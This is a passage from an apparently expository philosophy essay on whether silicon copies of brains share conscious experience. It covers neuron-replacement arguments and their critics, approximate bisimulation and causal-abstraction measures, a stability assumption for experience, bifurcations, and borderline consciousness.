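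This reply requires there to be borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers doubts. It also requires an assumption that Mogensen calls neural holism. Without this assumption, if the surgeons replaced all the visual neurons first, one might expect Joe to hear the crowd but see nothing, while insisting that the uniforms are bright. According to neural holism, this could not happen, because the remaining activity produces no experience except as part of the whole pattern. Both assumptions are controversial, but together they form a consistent position on which matching every part is not enough for consciousness. The reply addresses only the fading argument, so someone who thinks that silicon brains are conscious but see inverted colors needs a different answer.

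### Whether anyone experiences the change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) give such an answer in *Let's Dance!*. They call the person with the original visual cortex CarboBob and the one with the silicon cortex SiliBob. Flipping the switch changes which of them gives the reports. SiliBob's experience differs from CarboBob's, but it does not follow that anyone experiences a change. They accuse Chalmers of confusing a difference between experiences with an experience of change. They decline to decide whether CarboBob and SiliBob are one person or two, since any answer would assume that either material or organization determines whether someone is the same person.

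They also argue that the newly connected system would not experience a change. Remembering a color plausibly uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. If so, SiliBob sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue, because the silicon cortex now also produces the memory. In a variant, each flip replaces the whole brain with a copy made of the other material. The silicon brain could have existed without any earlier carbon brain, so the carbon brain's past experience should not affect what SiliBob experiences now.

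Chalmers agrees that nobody would notice anything. This objection adds an explanation that makes the failure to notice less strange. SiliBob is right about the present color and wrong only about how the apple looked a moment ago, and perhaps not even about that if the earlier experience belonged to someone else. Anyone who adopts this explanation still has to accept Chalmers's warning that colors might be changing unnoticed all the time.

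Van Heuveln and colleagues' objection bears mainly on inverted experience, and does less to help someone who thinks that silicon weakens or removes experience. They assume that SiliBob is conscious and sees a definite color. If SiliBob instead saw only a faint tint and judged it vivid, he would be wrong about his present experience, and a reconstructed memory would not explain that error. The objection therefore leaves the fading argument largely intact.

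### Whether history matters

Michael Tye accepts that a person would stay conscious while chips replaced their neurons one at a time. But he denies that a system of a billion people with radios, arranged to play the part of a brain, would have experiences. He concludes that what a system experiences depends on its history as well as its organization.

Flipping the switch cannot test this, because it does not give anyone a different past. Chalmers concedes the gap but thinks the view would require distant events to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the present physical system. He also notes that the fading argument can vary history by using a series of separately built systems that leads from the person to the radio network. Some system in the middle would presumably have weakened experiences and be wrong about them.

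Tye's comparison of the billion people to a large corporation also has a problem. It seems apt if the people reproduce only what we know about minds from common sense, such as that pain makes people complain. But then their network does not match a brain neuron for neuron, and that difference in organization could explain why it feels nothing. If the people do match the neurons one to one, the comparison is much weaker.

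Block objects that Tye relies on what seems plausible at every crucial point, and counts ten uses of "plausible" and its variants in Tye's discussion of the silicon case. Block also thinks that the radio network has no experience, but his reason is that it lacks the biological mechanisms that produce experience, whatever its past. Pautz and Stoljar explain that he still grants such a network beliefs and intelligence, because it has the right computational organization. He therefore accepts that the right organization guarantees judgments but denies that it guarantees experience. He has been more cautious about a silicon copy of a person that matches at the level of common-sense psychology, holding that no one has any idea what would justify believing that it is conscious or that it is not.

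### What the arguments would establish

If both arguments are sound, matching a brain at the grain of neurons is enough for the same experience, apart from very slight differences in shade. That would count against biological theories, on which experience requires more than organization. It may also conflict with integrated information theory (IIT). A chip with the right local behavior can have an intricate inner structure, and IIT's exclusion rule might then make the units of experience smaller than the chip. IIT could then assign the copy a different experience from the brain's, in which case its proponents would have to reject a premise, most naturally the one about noticing.

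The arguments do not show that any coarser match is insufficient for the same experience. When step 5 fails for a lookup table, the dancing argument no longer applies to the table, so it does not settle whether the table is conscious. The same goes for a brain that matches another only state by state, as the two tollbooths do. To show that a coarser match is insufficient, someone would need two systems that match in that way and a separate reason to think their experiences differ, such as the judgment that Block's conversation machine has no mind.

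Canonical functionalists, who hold that experience depends only on the quotient, can accept both of Chalmers's conclusions, since systems that match part by part also have the same quotient. Replacing neurons one at a time can't settle their disagreement with Chalmers, because it only produces pairs of systems about which they agree.

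## Approximate matches and gradual change in experience

An emulation with carefully chosen transition probabilities would still match its brain only approximately, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1 and nobody can measure or build one with perfect precision. Brains also change as people learn, so a brain rarely keeps exactly the same organization from one minute to the next. The neuron-replacement arguments avoid the problem of approximate matching by assuming that each chip responds exactly as its neuron would.

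Exact relations do not tolerate such differences. An arbitrarily small change to one probability can stop two states from being bisimilar (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*). If experience were invariant only under exact relations, organizational invariance might be true but would never apply to two real systems. Kanai and Ma accept that exact isomorphism is too strict a requirement for brains, and they describe the complete behavioral equivalence behind their quotient as an idealization. We therefore need relations that come in degrees to compare real systems.

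### Nearly lumpable partitions

In the three-state chain used earlier to illustrate lumpability, we could merge a and b because both had probability 0.5 of moving to c. Suppose better measurements show that b moves to c with probability 0.51 and stays in b with probability 0.19 instead of 0.2:

| From | To a | To b | To c | Total to {a, b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
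| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The totals for a and b now differ by 0.01, so we can no longer merge the two states. If a lamp lights only in c, the smallest exact description of the chain now has three states instead of two.

A partition is nearly lumpable with tolerance ε if, for any two states in the same block, the total probabilities of moving to any given block differ by at most ε. The blocks {a, b} and {c} meet this condition with ε = 0.01. We can build an approximate two-state chain by giving the merged block a 0.505 probability of moving to c, halfway between the true values for a and b. The approximation is close in the long run, when the three-state chain spends 55.82% of its time in c and the two-state chain spends 55.80%.

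Exact merging always gives a single smallest machine with the same behavior, which is why Kanai and Ma could call it canonical, but approximate merging may give several. Suppose three states will light a lamp at the next tick with probabilities 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and then stop. With a tolerance of 0.01, we can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, and nothing favors one choice over the other.

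Spork and colleagues call two chains "ε-perturbed bisimilar" if small changes to their transition probabilities would make them exactly bisimilar. This definition suits the search for smaller models, but, oddly, a chain can be ε-perturbed bisimilar to only one of two chains that are exactly bisimilar to each other. Deciding whether the relation holds is also NP-complete, so no known algorithm settles every large case quickly.

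### Distances between random machines

We can also ask how far apart two machines are. In 1999, Josée Desharnais, Prakash Panangaden and colleagues introduced a distance for probabilistic machines. The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are probabilistically bisimilar. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) describes such distances as "soft" extensions of bisimilarity.

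The original definition uses a specified family of tests. Each test gives every state a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the machine will accept a certain sequence of actions from that state. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their numbers on any test in the family.

We can also define the same distance by comparing the states' next steps. We treat each state's next-state probabilities as piles of sand and ask how much work it takes to reshape one state's piles into the other's. Moving sand between two states takes more work the farther apart they are. Mathematicians call this way of comparing piles the Kantorovich distance. The distance between two states thus depends on the distances between their successors, so we look for an assignment of distances that satisfies this condition for every pair of states at once.

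Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, studies an alternative that limits the difference at each step. A symmetric relation between states is an ε-bisimulation if, whenever it pairs s with t, the following holds for every action and every set X of states:

probability of moving from s into X ≤ probability of moving from t into the partners of X + ε.

The ε-distance between two states is, in effect, the smallest ε for which some relation of this kind pairs them. To show that two states are within 0.01 of each other, we need only find one such relation that pairs them with ε = 0.01.

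Two systems can have a tiny ε-distance and the largest possible Kantorovich distance. Suppose one communication channel always delivers a token and then resets. Another does the same, except that each time it has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently. The ε-distance between them is 0.001, because no single step differs by more than that. The Kantorovich distance, if it gives later steps full weight, is 1, the maximum. This is because the probability that the imperfect channel delivers n tokens in a row is 0.999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, while the perfect channel always succeeds.

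Desharnais proves that the ε-distance can also be defined in terms of next steps, using another standard way of comparing probabilities instead of the Kantorovich distance. Each measure therefore gives a consistent account of how far apart two systems are, so we need some other reason to apply one of them to experience.

### How long two systems must agree

The channels show that a small difference at each step can become a large difference over a run. Suppose two machines run side by side and, if they have agreed so far, agree at the next step with probability 0.999. The probability that they agree throughout is about 0.90 for 100 steps, 0.37 for 1,000 steps and 0.00005 for 10,000 steps. If each step takes a millisecond, the machines will probably agree for a tenth of a second and almost certainly disagree at some point within ten seconds.

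Whether this matters depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose the two-bit shift register and the minimized parity machine each have a 0.1% chance, at every tick, of storing the wrong value when they process the input:

| Machine | Correct at every tick up to 1,000 | In the correct state at tick 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift register | 37% | 99.8% |
| Parity machine | 37% | 57% |

The register loses each wrong bit within two ticks. The parity machine carries a mistake forward until another cancels it, so after 1,000 ticks its answer is little better than a guess. A brain emulation might behave like the register in some respects and like the parity machine in others. For example, the emulated person may soon recover from mishearing a syllable but be affected for years by a memory stored incorrectly.

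Comparing two systems over an unlimited time horizon seems too strict for experience. A brain and a copy with a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking down at each step would be as far apart as possible, even if both had the same headache this afternoon. Canonical functionalism faces this problem because it defines a state by its complete future behavior.

However, shortening the horizon to excuse small errors makes it easier for unfolded systems and lookup tables to qualify, unless the comparison covers the parts as well as the outputs. With a horizon of 20 inputs, the unfolded chain of 20 parity gates matches the original perfectly, and a complete lookup table becomes finite.

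The difference between two systems does not always grow with a longer horizon. Two channels with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2% per token are almost equally likely to deliver one token. The first has about a 50% chance of delivering 693 in a row, and the second about 25%. By 10,000 tokens both have almost certainly failed, so the difference is small again.

### Approximate causal abstraction

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern measure how well a simple causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a detailed one, so the system's parts matter. Their example is El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many locations, while the simple model has one variable for wind and one for temperature.

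Suppose we change the winds. In an exact abstraction, running the detailed model and then summarizing the temperatures gives the same state as summarizing the winds and then running the simple model. In an approximate abstraction, the two states may differ by up to α, the largest difference over all allowed interventions and background conditions.

Judging an approximation by its worst case may be too strict. We could raise a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does this. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern therefore also define a version that weights each detailed way of carrying out an intervention by its probability. A copy of a brain that went wrong only under a pattern of stimulation that almost never occurs would be a poor match by the worst-case measure but an excellent one on average.

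The final error also depends on whether we abstract or approximate first. If we abstract exactly and then alter the simple model's predictions by at most α, the final error is at most α. If we start with an approximate detailed model, abstracting can magnify its errors. For example, suppose an error of a tenth of a millivolt leaves a simulated neuron's voltage just below the firing threshold instead of just above it. In a model that records only whether the neuron fires, this becomes the largest possible error. A copy may therefore simulate membrane voltages very accurately but be inaccurate about which neurons fire.

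α also depends on how we measure the distance between states, and the paper leaves that choice to the researcher. One researcher may care about errors in predicted height, another about errors in predicted gender. Experience cannot depend on a researcher's interests, so a functionalist needs some other reason for weighting one difference more than another.

We can also describe a near match to one organization as an exact match to another. Geiger and colleagues imagine a neural network that fits the two-step matching circuit except for one pair of pictures, which it wrongly treats as the same. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different circuit with this exception built in. They argue that the simpler circuit might still explain the network better, for instance if the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. But whichever circuit explains more,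 an approximate copy of a brain has an exact organization of its own, and whether it shares the brain's experience depends on how experience varies between similar organizations.

### A chain of small differences

A functionalist would be wrong to say that organizations close enough to each other always go with exactly the same experience, unless closeness is much harder to achieve than it looks. If we weaken every connection between the neurons of a conscious brain by a thousandth of its original strength, then after 1,000 such steps no neuron affects any other. If no step changed the experience, the disconnected neurons would still have the brain's original experience.

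The argument works because approximate sameness is not transitive. If X is within 0.01 of Y, and Y is within 0.01 of Z, then X may be 0.02 from Z. Tolerances add in this way for ε-bisimulation. We can make an approximate relation transitive, as Spork and colleagues do for some of theirs, but its tolerances then no longer add in this way. If we make the relation transitive across all systems by counting any two as the same whenever small steps connect them, the brain and the disconnected neurons count as the same.

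Exact relations are transitive, but they avoid the problem because no two neighbors in the series match exactly. A defender of exact relations can say that the experience changes slightly at every step.

So experience must change somewhere in the series. It may change gradually, through many differences too small to notice, or it may jump at one step. Or there may be a stretch in which it is indeterminate whether the original experience is still present. These possibilities can be combined. For example, a headache might grow gradually milder until it was indeterminate whether any pain remained.

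Gradual change fits well with what we know about color. Neighboring shades can look alike even when the ends of a long series look very different, so "looks the same as" is not transitive either. A functionalist can therefore replace "small differences in organization make no difference to experience" with "small differences in organization make at most a small difference to experience". The second claim can hold over any number of steps because small differences in experience can add up to a large one.

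### Kanai and Ma's stability assumption

Kanai and Ma (2026) state this second claim precisely in their paper on simulated consciousness. They call an experiential property stable, for a given class of systems, if there is a constant L such that, for any two systems in the class,

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organization.

Their preservation result is that if two organizations differ by less than ε, the experiences differ by less than L × ε. They note that this follows immediately from the assumption.

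How useful the result is depends on L. Suppose we measure differences in organization and in experience on scales from 0 to 1, and an emulation's organization is within 0.001 of a brain's. If L is 10, their experiences differ by less than 0.01. If L is 1,000, we can conclude only that their experiences differ by less than 1, which allows almost any difference.

If a system is either conscious or not, with nothing in between, the assumption also implies that small enough steps never change whether a system is conscious. Two systems then differ in consciousness by 0 or 1. If their organizations differ by less than 1/L, this difference must be less than 1, and therefore 0. By the chain argument, the disconnected neurons are then conscious if the brain is. To avoid this conclusion, Kanai and Ma could apply the assumption only to a narrow class, such as healthy brains and their close copies. They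 could also allow degrees of consciousness, or borderline cases between 0 and 1.

They add a condition that seems to protect the assumption from counterexamples. If small physical differences can make large differences to experience, the measure of organization has to include the physical variables responsible. This is reasonable advice, but if we may change the measure whenever a small difference turns out to matter, nothing could count against the assumption. At the extreme, we could define the distance between two organizations as the difference between their experiences, and the assumption would be true by definition, with L = 1. The assumption is substantive only if we choose the measure before we know how the experiences compare.

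Ordinary life provides some support for the idea that small changes in organization change experience only slightly. Neurons die and connections change strength every day, yet people report that colors and pains seem much as they did before. But this evidence covers only small changes to working human brains, and it comes from reports, which depend on the same organization.

A mathematical argument also supports the stability assumption over short periods. If two machines differ by at most ε at each step, the probability that their runs differ anywhere in the next n steps is at most n × ε. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, that is at most 0.1. So if an experience depends smoothly on the probabilities of what a system does over a short period, the stability assumption holds with L roughly proportional to the length of the period. The argument gives no useful bound if experience depends on the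 unlimited future.

It also does not support theories that depend on the exact quotient. Changing one row of the three-state chain by 0.01 increased its smallest exact description from two states to three. If the richness of an experience depended on the number of states in the quotient, a tiny change in organization could make a large difference to experience.

### Thresholds and tipping points

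Many systems do change abruptly. Suppose a loop of neurons multiplies its activity by a fixed gain at every tick, up to a maximum of 100. Two versions start with an activity of 50, one with a gain of 1.01 and the other with a gain of 0.99:

| Tick | Gain 1.01 | Gain 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 70 | 100 | 24.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.002 |

The loops' gains differ by only two percentage points, and the loops behave almost alike from one tick to the next, but one settles at full activity and the other falls silent. Two loops will settle in different states if one gain is above 1 and the other below it, however close the gains are. Mathematicians call this kind of change in a system's long-run behavior a bifurcation.

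Sebastián and Martínez, in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024), argue that an arbitrarily small change at a lower level can abruptly change the stable states in which a system spends most of its time. They say philosophers often overlook this and tend to assume that an abrupt change in something can result only from an abrupt change in whatever it depends on. That assumption is true of a continuous system's behavior at each instant, but we often care more about its stable states. Sebastián and Martínez think Chalmers makes this mistake in his fading qualia argument, because he treats the sudden disappearance of experience after one more replacement as implausible.

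The objection weakens Chalmers's premise, but bifurcations in the brain's own activity cannot make experience vanish in his series, because the organization never changes and the network settles into the same states throughout. If experience vanished at one replacement, the tipping point would have to lie in something else, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. Someone who thinks experience depends on such a thing can use the objection, but a functionalist does not need it.

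Bifurcations matter more when the chips are slightly inaccurate. A small error in every chip could push a loop's gain from 1.01 to 0.99 and silence it. But such a change would usually affect what the person says and does, so it would not create a puzzle about a sudden, undetectable loss of experience. The stability assumption would fail near the bifurcation, unless the measure of organization compares the states that systems settle into.

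Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a different reason to expect jumps. A ring of 1,000 units, each copying the one before it, is integrated because it forms a loop. Removing one connection leaves a one-way chain, whose Φ as a whole is zero. If we measure organization by counting connections, a change of one part in a thousand has ended the experience of the whole. But if we gradually weaken that connection, cutting it makes less and less difference, so Φ should shrink gradually toward zero. Whether experience jumps therefore depends on how we measure changes in organization.

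The abrupt changes caused by the exclusion rule are harder to remove. Suppose two overlapping groups of neurons have system integrated information of 2.00 and 1.99. Lowering the first value by 0.02 makes the second group the conscious one, though it may have different members and a very different structure. Kanai and Ma's theory would have similar jumps if it used such a score to select a single grain.

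### Whether being conscious can be a borderline matter

A state between having some experience and having none is much harder to imagine than a pain growing milder or a color growing paler, since even the faintest experience is an experience. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, lists Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon among the philosophers who deny that such borderline cases exist, often because they find them inconceivable. If they are right, one small step in the series from the working brain to the disconnected neurons must end all experience.

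Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that consciousness has borderline cases. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. He finds the first two options very hard to believe, and argues that most versions of them still require a choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. For example, someone who thinks every electron is conscious must also say which collections of electrons are conscious subjects.

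That leaves either a sharp line or borderline cases. The main scientific theories of consciousness rest on features that come in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, how flexibly an animal learns or how well a system represents itself. None of them gives a reason for an exact cutoff. Schwitzgebel cites Michael Tye and others for this point about theories on which a state is conscious if enough of the brain can use it. According to Schwitzgebel's post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had defended the view that consciousness is vague, though not in detail, before he wrote a book on the question. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues that if experience is what it feels like to be a system that senses, remembers and acts, then it should have evolved as gradually as those abilities did.

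A defender of the sharp line could point to tipping points, such as water freezing or a loaded beam snapping. Schwitzgebel replies that even these changes pass through intermediate stages if we look closely enough. The loop with a gain of 0.99 also passes through them, taking hundreds of ticks to fall silent. Freezing also changes many properties of water together, whereas memory, attention and brain activity do not always change at the same moment during sleep, anesthesia or infant development. If consciousness switched on sharply while these changed slowly, it would have little to do with them, and it would be hard to see why it mattered. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be common and denies only that every transition must be perfectly sharp.

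Another possibility is that the sharp line separates no experience from the slightest possible experience, as having no money differs from having one cent. Schwitzgebel calls this the luminous penny view. It avoids a dramatic change at the line, but he doubts that any moderately complex animal has so little experience. If a lizard is conscious, its experience presumably has some of the detail of its eyesight. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, so we have to look for the minimal experience in ever simpler systems. He notes that Chalmers followed this reasoning as far as thermostats, which are no more complicated than a shift register.

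Schwitzgebel replies that critics who find borderline consciousness inconceivable are asking for something impossible. They want to imagine what a borderline state feels like, but if it definitely felt like something, it would not be borderline. We could equally complain that no one can show us a definite example of green that is only borderline green. He compares the critics to a student who rejects the square root of −1 because nobody can count that many sheep.

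This answer removes the need to imagine a borderline state from the inside, but it does not by itself show that such states exist. That depends largely on what consciousness is. *The Negative Semantic Argument* holds that on a fully reductive global workspace theory, consciousness is not an extra property beyond the brain's sharing of information. We would then stipulate, rather than discover, how closely a system must resemble the human workspace to count as conscious. On that view, the chain argument is no more troubling than the fact that removing one hair at a time eventually makes a person bald.

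Chalmers cannot dismiss the problem so easily, because he thinks that laws of nature connect organization with experience. Such a law might set a threshold for experience, give faint experience to very simple systems, or leave it indeterminate whether some systems are conscious. He doubts that consciousness has borderline cases, which counts against the last possibility, and his remarks about thermostats suggest that he leans toward faint experience in very simple systems.

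Indeterminacy raises its own problem. If the disconnected neurons are definitely not conscious and the intact brain definitely is, the series seems to need two sharp lines, one at each end of the borderline region. The usual reply is that these edges are vague too. Philosophers disagree about how to make sense of this, but the same problem arises for "bald" and "green", and few people conclude that baldness must begin at an exact number of hairs.

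Schwitzgebel, in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, describes how a borderline system might be built. On workspace theories, information becomes conscious when it "ignites", or suddenly becomes available throughout the system. An artificial system could instead make information available to some processes but not others, with many degrees between none and all. If such a partial ignition is a borderline case of consciousness, we could not find out whether the system was conscious by measuring it more precisely, because there would be no further fact to find.
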